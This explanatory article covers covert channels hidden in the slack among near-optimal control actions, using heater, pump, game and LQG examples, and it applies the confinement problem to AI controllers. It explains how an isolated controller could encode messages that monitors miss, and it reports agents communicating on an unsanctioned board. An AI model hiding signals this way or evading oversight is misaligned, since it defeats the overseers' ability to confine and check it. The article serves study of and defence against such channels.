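# Slack among near-optimal control actions as cover for hidden signals

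## Control actions, slack and covert signals

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly adjusts equipment to keep a physical process near a desired condition. Examples include thermostats, cruise controls and the software that runs a waterworks. Often several adjustments would work about equally well, and the controller has to choose one. Slack is the set of actions it could take in a given situation while still meeting the standard people set for it. When there is slack, the controller's choice can depend on something other than the job, such as a message. An observer who knew the code could then read the message from the equipment's behavior, and the equipment would still work as well as before. The subject combines control theory with the study of covert channels in computer security, and it bears on proposals to keep AI systems isolated while they do useful work.

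### The control loop

A small office has two identical electric heaters, one on the left wall and one on the right. The room is the *plant*, the system a controller acts on. Its *state* is the set of quantities that determine how it will behave next, here the air and wall temperatures. A thermometer supplies a *measurement*, an imperfect reading of part of the state. The heaters are the *actuators*, the parts through which the controller changes the plant. The occupants choose a *setpoint*, or target temperature, say 20 °C. Every ten minutes the controller compares the thermometer reading with the setpoint and switches each heater on or off. The room then warms or cools, which affects the next reading.

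A *cost* function measures how well this goes. For the office, it might add the price of electricity to a penalty for each degree away from 20 °C. Nobody can predict the weather or the open doors exactly, so engineers use the expected cost, which is the average over what might happen. J* is the lowest average cost per step that any controller could reach. Owners usually accept an average cost of up to J* + V, where V is the tolerable loss.

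The same idea applies to a single decision. Let Q(x,u) be the expected cost of taking action u in state x and acting optimally from then on. For a stated amount ε, the slack in state x is the set

S(x) = { u : Q(x,u) ≤ Q*(x) + ε },

where Q*(x) is the cost of the best action available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on a cool morning leaving both heaters off would cost 9 cents, running both would cost 8, and running either one alone would cost 5. Even with ε = 0 the slack then holds two actions, left and right, and they form an exact tie. If the right heater is a little worn and costs 5.1 cents, the tie disappears, and the slack at ε = 0 shrinks to the left heater. At ε = 0.2 cents both are back, as a near-tie.

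If each of a controller's actions adds at most ε to the cost of the best action, the total cost over n steps rises by at most nε, so the average stays within ε of J*. If the owner checks only the average, however, a single step can add more than ε. A controller could act optimally for a week and then use the whole week's allowance of extra cost in an afternoon. The amount of slack therefore depends on whether the owner's standard applies to each step or to the average, as well as on the plant.

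### Confinement, prisoners and hidden choices

Computer scientists met the underlying problem on shared machines. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. The program could write the data to a file that the owner can open. Other leaks are harder to close. The owner has to receive a bill, and the program can encode data in the amount; restricting the bill's form reduces this leak to a few bits or tens of bits but does not eliminate it. The program can also vary how heavily it loads the machine, which another program running at the same time can detect as a change in speed. Lampson reserved the term *covert channel* for paths of this last kind, which are "not intended for information transfer at all". A heater fits this description because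 its purpose is to warm a room.

Lampson's simplest rule, total isolation, forbids the confined program to call any other program. He thought this impractical for computers, and it is impossible for a controller, which has to act on the system it controls. His alternative, masking, lets the customer determine everything the program feeds into its outward channels, much as a buyer can work out a bill in advance from the vendor's published specifications. In control, masking becomes a fixed public rule for choosing the action. Where enforcement would take too many resources, Lampson suggested limiting the channel's capacity instead.

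The subject's other origin is the prisoners' problem of 1983, in which two prisoners need to plan an escape but can exchange messages only through a warden who reads every word. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), by the problem's inventor, describes the smallest possible solution. Every message has two encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The warden decrypts whichever form arrives, correctly finds nothing wrong with the text, and passes it on. The receiver reads the same text but also works out which form was sent, which gives up to one more bit. The office heaters offer the same kind of choice between two equivalent options.

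In one digital signature scheme that Simmons studied, a sender with a message of ℓ bits can choose among roughly 2^ℓ valid signatures, so the choice can carry about ℓ hidden bits, as many as the message itself. A cryptanalyst broke that scheme soon afterwards, but Simmons noted that this left the principle intact. In his 1983 construction, each hidden bit used up one bit of the protection against forgery. Similarly, a controller can signal through its choice between exactly tied actions without losing performance, but with a near-tie it loses a little performance every time it takes the worse action.

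A covert channel differs from a *side channel* in having a willing sender. *DFS Covert Channels on Multi-Core Platforms*, by Alagappan, Rajendran and colleagues, defines a side channel as one where the victim leaks information unintentionally, and a covert channel as one where an insider colludes with the reader. A burglar who infers from the electricity meter that the office is empty at weekends is exploiting a side channel. If the controller ran the left heater to tell the burglar that the office was empty, that would be a covert channel. The paper also demonstrates a covert channel that uses a processor's clock speed, a physical setting that computers regulate automatically. Two colluding programs on one server used it to pass up to 20 bits a second.

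Sabotage is usually easier to detect than a leak. Lampson noted that a program may injure its customer either by failing to perform as advertised or by leaking. He saw no general technical cure for bad performance short of certifying the program, but wrong outputs do give the customer evidence of it, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. In the office, sabotage means a cold room or a large bill. Sending a signal by choosing between two equally good heaters changes neither the temperature nor the bill, so an owner who checks only those would catch the sabotage and miss the signal.

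### Counting the bits

Information theory puts a size on such a signal. The *entropy* of a message M,

H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m),

measures in bits how uncertain an observer is about M before seeing anything. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and a two-headed coin has none. *Mutual information*,

I(M;U) = H(M) − H(M|U),

measures how much of that uncertainty disappears, on average, once the observer sees U. The term H(M|U) is the uncertainty that remains.

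Let M be the result of a fair coin toss, and let the controller's action U be to run the left heater for heads and the right heater for tails. An observer who knows the code and has a clear view learns the result, so I(M;U) is 1 bit. If the observer is behind a frosted window and mistakes one heater for the other one time in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and he learns about 0.53 bits. If he is wrong half the time, the mutual information between the toss and what he sees is zero.

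*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information per use that any way of choosing the inputs can achieve. By a standard theorem, suitable coding can carry messages at any rate below capacity with arbitrarily few errors. The observer behind the frosted window could therefore receive about one reliable bit every two steps. Lampson had already pointed out that noise is weak protection, because a program's effect on the system can be arbitrarily small and still carry a message, perhaps very slowly, as long as it is not zero.

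*Covert capacity* is the most bits per step that a controller's choices can reliably carry to a given receiver under the standard it must meet. The standard determines the slack, and the receiver's view determines the noise. If the office needs exactly one heater at every step, and the receiver has a clear view, the covert capacity is 1 bit every ten minutes, or 144 bits a day, enough for 18 characters of ordinary text. On a warm day the office needs neither heater, and the capacity falls to zero. (Controllers that set a continuous quantity, such as a valve opening, need a different formula.)

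A message's length in bits is a poor guide to the damage it can do, because one bit is enough to start a plan that two parties have agreed on beforehand.

### When an action leaks nothing

The *receiver* is whoever or whatever observes the plant or its actuators and decodes the message. The *monitor* is the person or system that checks the controller's actions and results. To do so the monitor uses the *public record*, Y: the measurements, settings and clock readings that the monitor also holds and that the controller cannot alter. (The controller does affect the next temperature by heating the room. It cannot change the reading afterwards.)

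Most of what a controller does follows from Y. The heaters come on because the room is cold, and nobody needs a hidden message to account for it. What matters is whether the action reveals anything about M that the record does not already contain, and conditional mutual information measures exactly that:

I(M;U|Y) = H(U|Y) − H(U|M,Y).

The first term is the uncertainty about the action for someone who holds the record, and the second is the uncertainty for someone who also knows the message. The actions leak nothing about M when I(M;U|Y) = 0.

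A controller that follows a published function of the record, U = g(Y), always meets this criterion. For example, the function might prescribe that whenever one heater is enough, the left one runs in even-numbered hours and the right one in odd-numbered hours. Anyone who holds Y then knows U, so H(U|Y) = 0. Also knowing M cannot increase this entropy, so the second term is zero too, and the difference is zero for every message and every code. M does not affect the record either, because each new temperature depends on the weather and on earlier actions, which depended on the record alone. The monitor can check compliance by computing g(Y) and comparing it with what the heaters did.

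Suppose instead that the log reads left, right, right, left, that the costs were equal each time, and that no rule accounts for the order. If the sequence looks like fair coin tosses, H(U|Y) is 1 bit per step, and the leak could be anywhere from 0 to 1 bit per step. A controller that breaks ties at random leaks nothing, because knowing the message would not help anyone predict the next heater. A controller that sends one bit of a message at each step leaks the full bit. The two logs can look alike, since a well-encrypted message has the same statistics as coin tosses. An unexplained choice therefore does not prove a leak, but the monitor can still use H(U|Y) as an upper bound on the leak.

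Encryption also complicates the definition of M. If the controller and the receiver share a secret key, the log can be statistically independent of the message taken by itself, so the formula gives zero even though the receiver can read the whole message. M therefore has to include both the message and any shared key. Computer security has a similar but stricter criterion, *noninterference*, which roughly requires that nothing a low-clearance user sees depends on what a high-clearance user does. Lecture slides from Purdue University suggest that this may be too strict, using the example of a stream cipher, a method of encryption. The encrypted text changes with the secret, but a reader without the key learns nothing from it. The intended reader of a covert channel has to be assumed to have the key, which is a reason to prefer the stricter criterion here.

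U has to include everything about the action that a receiver might see, including the exact moment a heater turns on. A rule that specifies the heater but not the exact second leaves the choice of timing unexplained.

### What a working channel needs

A leak, as the formula defines it, is a usable channel only if the controller is free to choose between actions, a receiver can see the choice, and the monitor cannot tell it from normal operation.

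On a freezing night both heaters have to run, which leaves no slack for a hidden signal. Even when there is slack, the receiver may be unable to tell which heater is running. If the office has no windows and an outsider can read only the total power consumption, left and right look identical to him and the covert capacity is zero. A second thermometer near the left wall would restore the capacity for anyone who could read it. A signal also needs a background of innocent variation to stay hidden. If the left heater has run alone for three winters, any monitor who reads the log will notice an alternating pattern that begins one Monday, even though it uses no more power and keeps the room just as warm. A controller that has always broken ties at random provides the necessary variation.

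A defender can stop the channel by removing any one of these conditions, but some are better targets than others. Relying on the receiver being unable to observe the plant requires the defender to know everything that could observe it. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and a physical plant gives off heat, sound and vibration as well as data. Relying on the monitor requires a statistical model of normal behaviour good enough to expose a sender who knows the same model. The freedom to choose is the only condition the plant's designers can inspect directly, because it follows from the cost function and the standard.

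### Controllers without a network

Security researchers already study hidden communication in industrial plants, usually with malware as the sender. Lamshöft's doctoral dissertation, *Information Hiding in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), examines covert channels in automation protocols, process data and clock-synchronisation protocols, and lists earlier work on channels in the control loop itself.

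When an AI system is the controller, the control software itself is a possible sender. An operator who distrusts the system can cut it off from the internet and other computers and let it do nothing but run the equipment. This closes the digital paths but leaves the one through the actuators, which the system has to move to do its job. Possible receivers include anything else with sensors on the same plant and a later copy of the system that reads the plant's history. Lampson required a confined program to have no memory from one call to the next, but a heated room doesn't meet that requirement because its walls stay warm for hours.

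Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, applied the confinement problem to AI, and later writers kept Lampson's terms. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) lists Lampson's masking and enforcement rules as the minimum for confining an AI system, and adds that even a physically isolated system might set up a covert channel by manipulating hardware components. In *The AI containment problem*, Yampolskiy gives the example of an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan and could use it to send Morse code.

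Neither the fan nor the clock-speed demonstration is an example of an AI system signalling through a plant, because the fan is hypothetical and people wrote both the sending and receiving programs in the demonstration. The *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, describes agents communicating through a digital channel rather than a physical one. It reports that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board in a shared package repository.

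Some remedies in the containment literature suit controllers better than others. The strictest, which Babcock calls information-theoretic containment, asks the AI only a few multiple-choice questions, because a few bits of output leave no room for hidden messages. This is hard to apply to a controller, which in effect answers a multiple-choice question at every step. The office heating controller answers 144 a day, and a controller that acts once a second answers 86,400.

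Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, propose adding noise to an AI's intended outputs to remove hidden messages. If two heaters are exactly tied, a separate switch that swapped them at random half the time would make every receiver who sees only the heaters wrong half the time, without affecting how well the room is heated. If one action controls the room better than the other, the same switch would make the control worse. They also warn that disconnecting a machine from the internet does not protect the tests that people run on it or the systems that monitor it.

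A controller that has to vary its choices, for instance to spread wear between two heaters, can replace true randomness with a published program that computes random-looking numbers from a starting number, the seed. If the seed is public and someone other than the controller picked it, the monitor can recompute every choice, and H(U|Y) is zero again.

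## Ties and near-ties among discrete actions

When n actions are exactly tied, a controller can take any of them without losing performance, and an observer who sees which one it took can learn up to log₂ n bits. No code can exceed this limit, because an observer cannot learn more about a message from a choice than the choice's entropy, which is highest, at log₂ n, when all n actions are equally likely. Two tied heaters give 1 bit, four give 2 and a thousand give about 10. The number of bits grows slowly with n, but n grows very quickly with the number of units when the controller chooses a combination of them.

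### Twelve pumps

Suppose a waterworks has 12 identical pumps feeding one main, and current demand requires 5 of them. The controller can pick the 5 in 12!/(5!·7!) = 792 ways, and all of them deliver the same water at the same cost. Each dispatch, or decision about which pumps run, can therefore carry log₂ 792 ≈ 9.6 bits. With a new dispatch every hour, this comes to about 231 bits a day. The office heaters carried 144 bits a day with six times as many decisions.

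The figure changes with demand. It peaks at 9.9 bits when 6 pumps have to run, falls to 3.6 bits when one pump is enough, and is zero when all 12 have to run.

It also assumes that switching is free. A controller that used all 792 choices would replace about three running pumps every hour, which wears out motors. If the owner allows at most one swap an hour, the controller can either keep the same pumps running or swap one of the 5 running pumps for one of the 7 idle ones. That leaves 36 choices an hour, or about 124 bits a day. If the owner allows switching only when demand changes, the controller chooses among 7 idle pumps when it needs a sixth and among 6 running pumps when it can stop one. A day with one such rise and fall offers 5.4 bits. The pumps are still identical, but most of the ties are gone because the cost now depends on which pumps were already running.

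These figures assume the receiver can see every pump. A receiver who sees only the pressure in the main gets no information. If the pumps stand in two halls of six and he can read one hall's electricity meter, he learns how many of the 5 running pumps are in that hall. That count has six possible values, 0 to 5, so he gets at most 2.6 bits per dispatch.

### Where ties come from

Identical units are the most obvious source of ties, and symmetric layouts are another. A warehouse robot that meets a pillar in the middle of an aisle can pass it on either side. *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) includes a small test of this kind, in which an agent starts in one corner of a 4 × 4 grid and earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the opposite corner within eight moves. The 20 shortest routes take six moves, and the two spare moves add 296 longer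 routes that stay on the grid and earn the same reward. Together, the 316 routes could carry about 8.3 bits. The paper's method sent one of 128 messages, or 7 bits, with optimal or nearly optimal accuracy and reward. The shortest routes alone carry only about 4.3 bits, so the method also needed the longer ones. A standard learning method with a perfect decoder got the message right only slightly more than half the time.

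A linear program minimises a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. If two solutions tie for the lowest cost, every mixture of the two has that cost as well. Suppose two power stations burn the same fuel at the same price, can each supply up to 80 megawatts, and together have to supply 100. Every split from 20/80 to 80/20 costs the same. In whole megawatts that makes 61 choices, or 5.9 bits. A receiver who can read tenths of a megawatt could distinguish 601 splits, or 9.2 bits, so the precision of the receiver's meter limits how much information the choice of split can carry.

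The order of tasks is an easily overlooked way to hide a signal. If a controller has to rinse ten filters overnight and the order doesn't matter, it can choose among 3,628,800 orders, which is enough to encode nearly 22 bits in one routine job.

No two real pumps are identical; they may differ slightly in wear or in distance from the main. Many exact ties exist because the cost function ignores such differences, so a designer can find these ties by reading the cost function, without inspecting the equipment.

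### Programs that recognised each other

In a student programming contest in Cambridge, some programs signalled to each other through their choice among tied actions. Entrants wrote programs to play a variant of Connect-4, in which two players drop tokens into seven columns, or pass, and try to line up four. Murdoch and Zieliński (2004), in *Covert Channels for Collusion in Online Computer Games*, describe how three people from their research group entered ten programs each. All thirty could force at least a draw against any opponent, and their strategy often left them several equally safe moves. The programs recognised each other by which of these moves they chose, and the ones assigned to lose then let their partners win.

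The organisers had banned open communication, and a program received only the number of each move from its opponent. The rules did not explicitly forbid collusion. The two programs chosen as winners finished the league with 58 wins, 26 draws and no losses, for 142 points each. The best independent program had 99. The group's programs took all five places in the knockout stage.

Murdoch and Zieliński compare the moves of independent players to noise on a radio channel. Every move arrives as the opponent made it, but an outsider choosing among good moves may happen to pick the ones a partner would have picked. A program that mistook him for a partner would throw the game. Waiting for more moves makes this mistake less likely. If an outsider picks uniformly at random among m moves each time, he matches an expected sequence of k moves with probability 1/mᵏ. The programs decided after ten moves,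 when between 960 and 5,760 sequences were possible, so the risk of a false match was at most about 1 in 960. (The paper has "at least", which must be a slip.) The programs used a capacity of 10 bits or more to determine little beyond whether the opponent was a partner.

The estimate depends on outsiders choosing evenly. Murdoch and Zieliński assumed this because they knew little about how other entrants would play. But a rival with fixed habits could have matched more often or never.

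In a plant, anything else that changes the equipment, such as an operator swapping pumps by hand, adds the same kind of noise. This noise matters most to a receiver who does not yet know whether a controller is signalling. Even so, two hourly dispatches of the twelve pumps have 627,264 possible outcomes, so a controller could identify itself to a waiting partner within two hours with very little risk of a false alarm.

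The contest is good evidence that the channel works under real rules, with opponents whom the senders did not control. It is weak evidence about concealment, because nobody was looking for collusion. (The paper does propose some defences.)

### Near-ties and random policies

Most choices in control are not exact ties. The *value gap* of an action,

Δ(x,u) = Q(x,u) − Q*(x),

is how much more u costs than the best action in state x. It is zero for an exact tie and at most ε for a near-tie. Over a long run, the amount by which a controller's average cost exceeds J* is the average gap of the actions it takes. A signal that uses near-ties therefore has a price, and the owner's tolerable loss V is the budget for it.

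A *policy* assigns a probability to each action in each state. Engineers often want a policy that varies its actions, for example so that a learning system can try things out. The policy's entropy, H(U|X), measures how unpredictable the action is to someone who knows the state. A controller that follows such a policy needs a source of randomness, and an encrypted message can serve as one. If the controller uses the message to make each random choice, it can keep the same action frequencies and average cost, but the entropy in its actions now carries information.

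Sokota and colleagues use a one-step game to illustrate how much reward is lost by signalling. A sender learns which of two equally likely messages to send and then takes one of three actions, with rewards of 4, 3 and 0. A receiver sees the action and guesses the message, and a correct guess earns both players a bonus ζ. If the sender always takes the best action, the receiver has to guess blindly and the expected total is 4 + ζ/2. If the sender takes the best action for one message and the second-best for the other, the receiver is always right and the expected total is 3.5 + ζ. Sending one bit therefore lowers the average reward from the action by 0.5, and signalling gives a higher total when ζ is greater than 1.

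Two players who learn independently may never learn to signal this way. Once the sender settles on the best action, the receiver has no reason to pay attention to it, so the sender gains nothing by varying it. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. This is some reason to doubt that such channels arise easily by accident, but it doesn't prevent signaling between a sender and receiver who have agreed on a code or share the same software.

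If the sender plays the game repeatedly and the owner checks only the average reward, even a small allowed loss leaves room for a surprisingly large signal. An average loss of 0.01 per step allows about 0.08 bits per step, a loss of 0.1 allows about 0.47, and a loss of 0.5 allows about 1.14. Capacity therefore grows more slowly than the allowed loss, rising about fourteenfold when the loss rises fiftyfold. The last figure is above 1 because the best use of that allowance includes the worthless third action about 4% of the time. Taking a bad action rarely lowers the average reward only slightly, and the action is informative because it is rare. If the owner instead limited the loss to 1 at every step, the sender could not use the third action and the capacity would be exactly 1 bit per step.

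### Pictures in Cartpole and Pong

Sokota and colleagues ran their main experiments on two standard test problems for machine learning. In Cartpole, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In Pong, an early video game, the controller moves a paddle up or down to return a ball. The messages were black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels (256 bits) for Cartpole and 22 × 22 pixels (484 bits) for Pong.

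Each game offered only two actions, and the researchers note that neither was redundant. Each action can therefore carry at most 1 bit, so an image needs at least as many actions as it has pixels. The slack came from the timing and order of the actions. A cart that goes left and then right ends up in much the same place as one that goes right and then left, and a paddle can reach the ball by many paths.

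The method first trained a policy to earn a high reward while staying as random as possible, then replaced the randomness with the message. When the actuators were reliable, the receiver recovered every pixel of the images correctly, and the controller still earned the highest possible return in both games.

The researchers then added actuator noise, which replaced some of the controller's actions with random ones. The receiver saw only the actions the game carried out. With 5% of actions random, the Cartpole controller still balanced the pole perfectly, and the errors in the image were hard to see. In Pong the image arrived intact at that noise level, but the controller won only about 80% of its games. The researchers think this is because a random action does more harm in Pong, while Pong has more room for a message. When half of all actions were random, both the control and the message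 failed. Such noise is therefore a poor defence against a sender with a long run of moves, because it can ruin the control before it ruins the signal.

*Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (Sokota, Sam and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, replaced the images with English text written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its policies achieved perfect scores in 100 out of 100 games and still had enough randomness to carry the text. Receivers made fewer errors when the method accounted for which sentences GPT-2 was likely to write, since predictable text contains fewer bits.

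A perfect score did not rule out a hidden message, because a game's score is coarse. A pole that wobbles scores the same as one that stands still. Individual pushes may be near-ties by any finer measure of balance, but whole sequences of them can tie exactly on score. Many industrial standards are equally coarse, such as a requirement to keep a tank from overflowing.

The 2022 paper suggests that a sender could use the method under hostile observation and deny having communicated. This claim relies on a proof that the sender takes actions with the same probabilities as the ordinary policy, but the proof holds only on average over all possible messages. For a particular message, the action probabilities and the expected return generally differ from those of the ordinary policy. In the one-step game, suppose the ordinary policy takes the actions worth 4 and 3 equally often, and the sender always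 takes the first action for one message and the second for the other. A monitor who watched many senders with different messages would see the usual mixture, but one who watched the same message sent repeatedly would see the same action every time.

The proof also uses a random policy as its baseline. An owner who didn't need randomness could ask for a policy that always takes the best action, and any signalling would then be immediately noticeable. In both papers, people designed the code and gave the sender and receiver the same copy of the ordinary policy. Neither paper tested whether a learning system would develop such a code by itself.

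### When the receiver sees only the plant

In these experiments the receiver had a record of every action. In a real plant he may see only the effects. Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, studied a receiver who observes the state at every step but never the controller's commands. The plant itself is then the channel, and its unpredictability is the noise. They proved that the capacity, when performance does not matter, is the largest value that any policy can give to

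I(U;X′|X) = H(X′|X) − H(X′|X,U),

where X is the present state, U the action and X′ the next state. This is how much the next state reveals about the action to a receiver who already knows the present one. Actions with identical effects on the state add nothing, so twelve pumps on one main have no capacity at all for a receiver who sees only the pressure.

Performance can be included by changing variables to w(x,u), the long-run share of steps on which the plant is in state x and the controller takes action u. The average reward is a weighted sum of these shares, and the information rate is a concave function of them, so finding the highest rate for a given minimum reward is a convex problem, in which every local maximum is a global one. The solution is an upper limit on the rate of every possible code. An owner could compute it before putting a controller into service, given a finite list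 of states and actions and an accurate model of how each state and action lead to the next state. The limit applies only to the receiver in the model, and someone with an extra sensor could receive information at a higher rate.

Wu and colleagues tested these ideas on small games. In Lucky Wheel, a player turns a wheel clockwise or anticlockwise between three regions, which are worth 5, −5 and 0 points per step. The wheel fails to move one time in five. A receiver learns which way the player turned it only when it moves, so at most 0.8 bits per step get through. To reach that rate, the player has to turn the wheel both ways equally often, which lowers the average reward to zero. The highest-reward policy alternates between the regions worth 5 and 0 and earns 2.5 points per step, but it is completely predictable and so carries no message. If the player has to stay within 10% of the best reward,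 the convex problem gives a capacity of about 0.2 bits per step.

Every region of the wheel has a single best direction, so each hidden bit lowers the reward. Capacity is a concave function of the required reward, so the first small reductions in reward add the most bits, as in the one-step game.

Capacity is a limit for very long messages, so the researchers also trained neural networks to send short ones. When training put nearly all the weight on reward, the networks reproduced the best policy for the wheel and the receiver got half the bits wrong, no better than guessing. In a second game, Catch the Ball, the player moves a board along the bottom of a small grid to catch falling balls. The game has 27 states and 3 actions. In the version without noise, the networks sent one bit every five steps with no errors, while the average reward fell about 10%, from 1.66 to 1.5. Allowing one wrong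 bit in 10,000 raised the reward to 1.6, still under 4% below the original. In a noisier version, the networks could send fewer bits at the same reliability and reward.

Cartpole and Pong showed no loss, but the comparison with these losses is loose because the receiver saw less and the rewards came from different games. The percentages also come from one trained code, and a better code could lose less.

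### Schedules that are good enough

Near-ties also appear when nobody can compute the best action in time. Each day, operators of many electricity markets decide which power plants will run in each hour of the next day, a problem known as unit commitment. Some of its variables can only be on or off, which makes it a mixed-integer program (MIP), and large MIPs are hard to solve exactly. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs (2018) explain in *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment* that the deadline for publishing results often leaves no time to find a provably optimal schedule. The software therefore stops when the cost of the cheapest schedule found so far is within a set tolerance, called the MIP gap, of a lower bound that no schedule can beat. Every schedule inside the tolerance is acceptable, so the tolerance works like the tolerable loss V and creates slack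 even if the optimum is unique.

Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008), in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, show how different schedules with nearly equal costs can be. They used data from New England's grid operator, with 276 generators and 24 hourly periods. The cheapest schedule cost $8.07 million. By varying one technical setting of an older solution method, they produced eleven others that cost 0.53% to 1.82% more. Each of these changed the surplus (revenue minus the costs stated in the generator's offer) of 109 to 141 generators. Some generators ran at a loss in several of these schedules but did not run at all in the cheapest one.

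The paper is about fairness, not hidden messages. But a scheduler free to choose among the eleven schedules could send log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits a day to anyone able to tell them apart. The true capacity is probably much higher, because the researchers generated only eleven schedules and a day's schedule contains 6,624 on-or-off decisions. Nobody seems to have counted how many combinations fall within a typical tolerance.

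A smaller tolerance allows fewer schedules, but those that remain may still be very different. Sioshansi and colleagues found that individual payments can vary significantly even among schedules within a minuscule fraction of a percent of the optimum, and that the differences do not shrink steadily as schedules get closer to it. They also point out that several schedules may be exactly optimal, so even a perfect solver would have to select one of them.

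Solver tolerance also produces innocent variation. An honest program that stops at a time limit may return a different schedule on a faster computer or with a slightly different setting, so a monitor who reruns the problem and gets another answer has learned little. He can see from the reported gap that the schedule is within, say, half a percent of the bound, but he cannot tell whether it arose by chance or was chosen to carry a message.

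How much an outsider can learn about the schedule depends on what the market publishes. The usual pricing method calculates prices from the schedule the operator chose, so near-optimal schedules with almost the same total cost can produce different prices. Eldridge and colleagues found that approximate convex hull pricing removes this erratic behaviour because it calculates prices from all the generators' offers, without using the chosen schedule. They wanted to limit arbitrary transfers of wealth between generators, but the change would also prevent a receiver who sees only the prices from learning which schedule the operator picked. The generators' owners would still know, because they receive the instructions to start and stop.

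## Small deviations in continuous control

Whether two pumps or two game moves are equally good depends on the particular plant or game. But a controller that sets a continuous quantity, such as a valve opening or a motor's position, almost always has near-ties, because settings slightly above or below the best one are nearly as good.

Suppose the best opening for a valve is 40%, and opening it to 41% costs an extra 0.01 cents. The cost curve is flat at the best setting, since otherwise a small move in one direction would lower the cost. The extra cost of a small deviation s therefore comes from the curvature and is roughly cs², where c measures how sharply the cost curves. Opening the valve to 42% costs an extra 0.04 cents. Opening it to 40.1% instead of 41% makes the deviation a tenth as large and the extra cost a hundredth as large, or 0.0001 cents.

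If the extra cost of an action is c times the square of its deviation from the best action, then the slack for a tolerance ε consists of every action within √(ε/c) of the best one. This formula fails if the cost has a kink at its minimum, or if the best action is at the end of the range, such as a fully open valve, because the extra cost can then grow in proportion to the deviation.

An interval contains infinitely many actions, so the capacity depends on how finely a receiver can distinguish them through the noise.

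### Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control

Engineers have a standard model for this kind of problem, called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. Take a microscope whose stage drifts at random by about a micrometre every tenth of a second, and a motor that pushes it back. The state x is the distance from the target position, and the action u is the motor's correction. The next state is

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t.

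A is the share of an error that remains if nobody corrects it, B is the effect of one unit of action, and w is the drift. The model is *linear* because doubling x, u and w doubles the next state. It is *Gaussian* because the drift at each step is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean zero and variance (average square) Ψ, and *quadratic* because each step adds a penalty of Fx² + Gu², where F weights the error and G weights the use of the motor.

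The best action in this model is always a fixed multiple of the state, u = −Kx. The multiple K depends on a number Γ, defined so that Γx² is the total extra cost, now and later, of starting with an error of x. It solves the Riccati equation,

Γ = F + A²Γ − A²B²Γ²/(G + B²Γ),

and K = ABΓ/(G + B²Γ). The lowest average cost is J* = ΓΨ, because each step's drift creates a new error with an average square of Ψ.

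For the microscope, let A = B = F = Ψ = 1 and G = 0, so that errors persist until the motor removes them and using the motor carries no penalty. Then Γ = 1 and K = 1. The motor cancels the whole error at every step, so the next error is only the new drift, and J* = 1.

### Control plus a signal

Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems*, worked out how fast such a controller can send a message to a receiver who sees the state exactly. (Both had worked on the Lucky Wheel study.) The controller's average cost may not exceed J* + V. They proved that the best policy is

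u_t = −K x_t + s_t,

where s is a Gaussian signal with mean zero, independent of the state and the disturbance. The controller does its normal job and adds the signal on top.

The signal's extra cost is

Tr((BᵀΓB + G)Φ).

In a plant with several states and actuators, x, u and s are lists of numbers and the other symbols are matrices. Φ is the covariance matrix of s, which gives the variance of each part of the signal and how the parts vary together. Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped, and Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The G term is the cost of the additional actuator effort, and the BᵀΓB term is the cost of the state errors the signal causes. For a single state and actuator, the expression is (B²Γ + G)Φ.

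The receiver knows the model and has seen x_t, so he can subtract the part of x_{t+1} that follows from x_t. This leaves Bs_t + w_t, the signal plus the disturbance. This is the textbook Gaussian channel, for which good codes already exist.

Chen and Gündüz used three facts to show that no other policy does better. A Gaussian signal has the highest entropy for a given variance. Making the signal stronger in some states and weaker in others cannot raise the rate above that of a signal of constant strength with the same average power. And −Kx is still the optimal way to control the plant, whatever noise the signal adds. A designer can therefore solve the control and signalling problems separately.

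Charalambous and several co-authors had developed much of this theory earlier. In *Capacity Achieving Distributions & Information Lossless Randomized Strategies for Feedback Channels with Memory*, Charalambous, Kourtellaris and Loyka (2016) showed that the best strategy for a class of Gaussian channels splits into a deterministic part, which solves an LQG control problem, and a random part, which carries the information. They also noted that randomness does not help in ordinary LQG control. An honest controller of this kind therefore has no reason to vary its actions at random, unlike a game player with several equally good moves.

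In a footnote, Chen and Gündüz credit a 2017 paper by Charalambous, Kourtellaris and Tzortzis with a similar result for exactly this setting. That paper identified the linear Gaussian form of the best policy and an equivalent optimisation problem, but gave no closed formula for the capacity. In *Signalling and Control in Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024), Charalambous and Louka studied controllers with only partial observations of the state, and defined a "control-coding capacity" as the highest rate at which a controller can send messages while keeping its average cost within a limit.

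### Bits per step

For one state and one actuator, the capacity in bits per step is

C(V) = ½ log₂(1 + V/(J* + GΨ/B²)).

The fraction in the formula is the signal-to-noise ratio at the receiver. A budget of V allows a signal of variance Φ = V/(B²Γ + G). This signal adds variance B²Φ to the state, and the disturbance adds variance Ψ, so the ratio is B²Φ/Ψ.

The denominator, J* + GΨ/B², is what the control cost would be if all the plant's random motion came from the controller. To produce the disturbance itself, the actuator would need actions with variance Ψ/B², and each unit of variance would add G to the cost.

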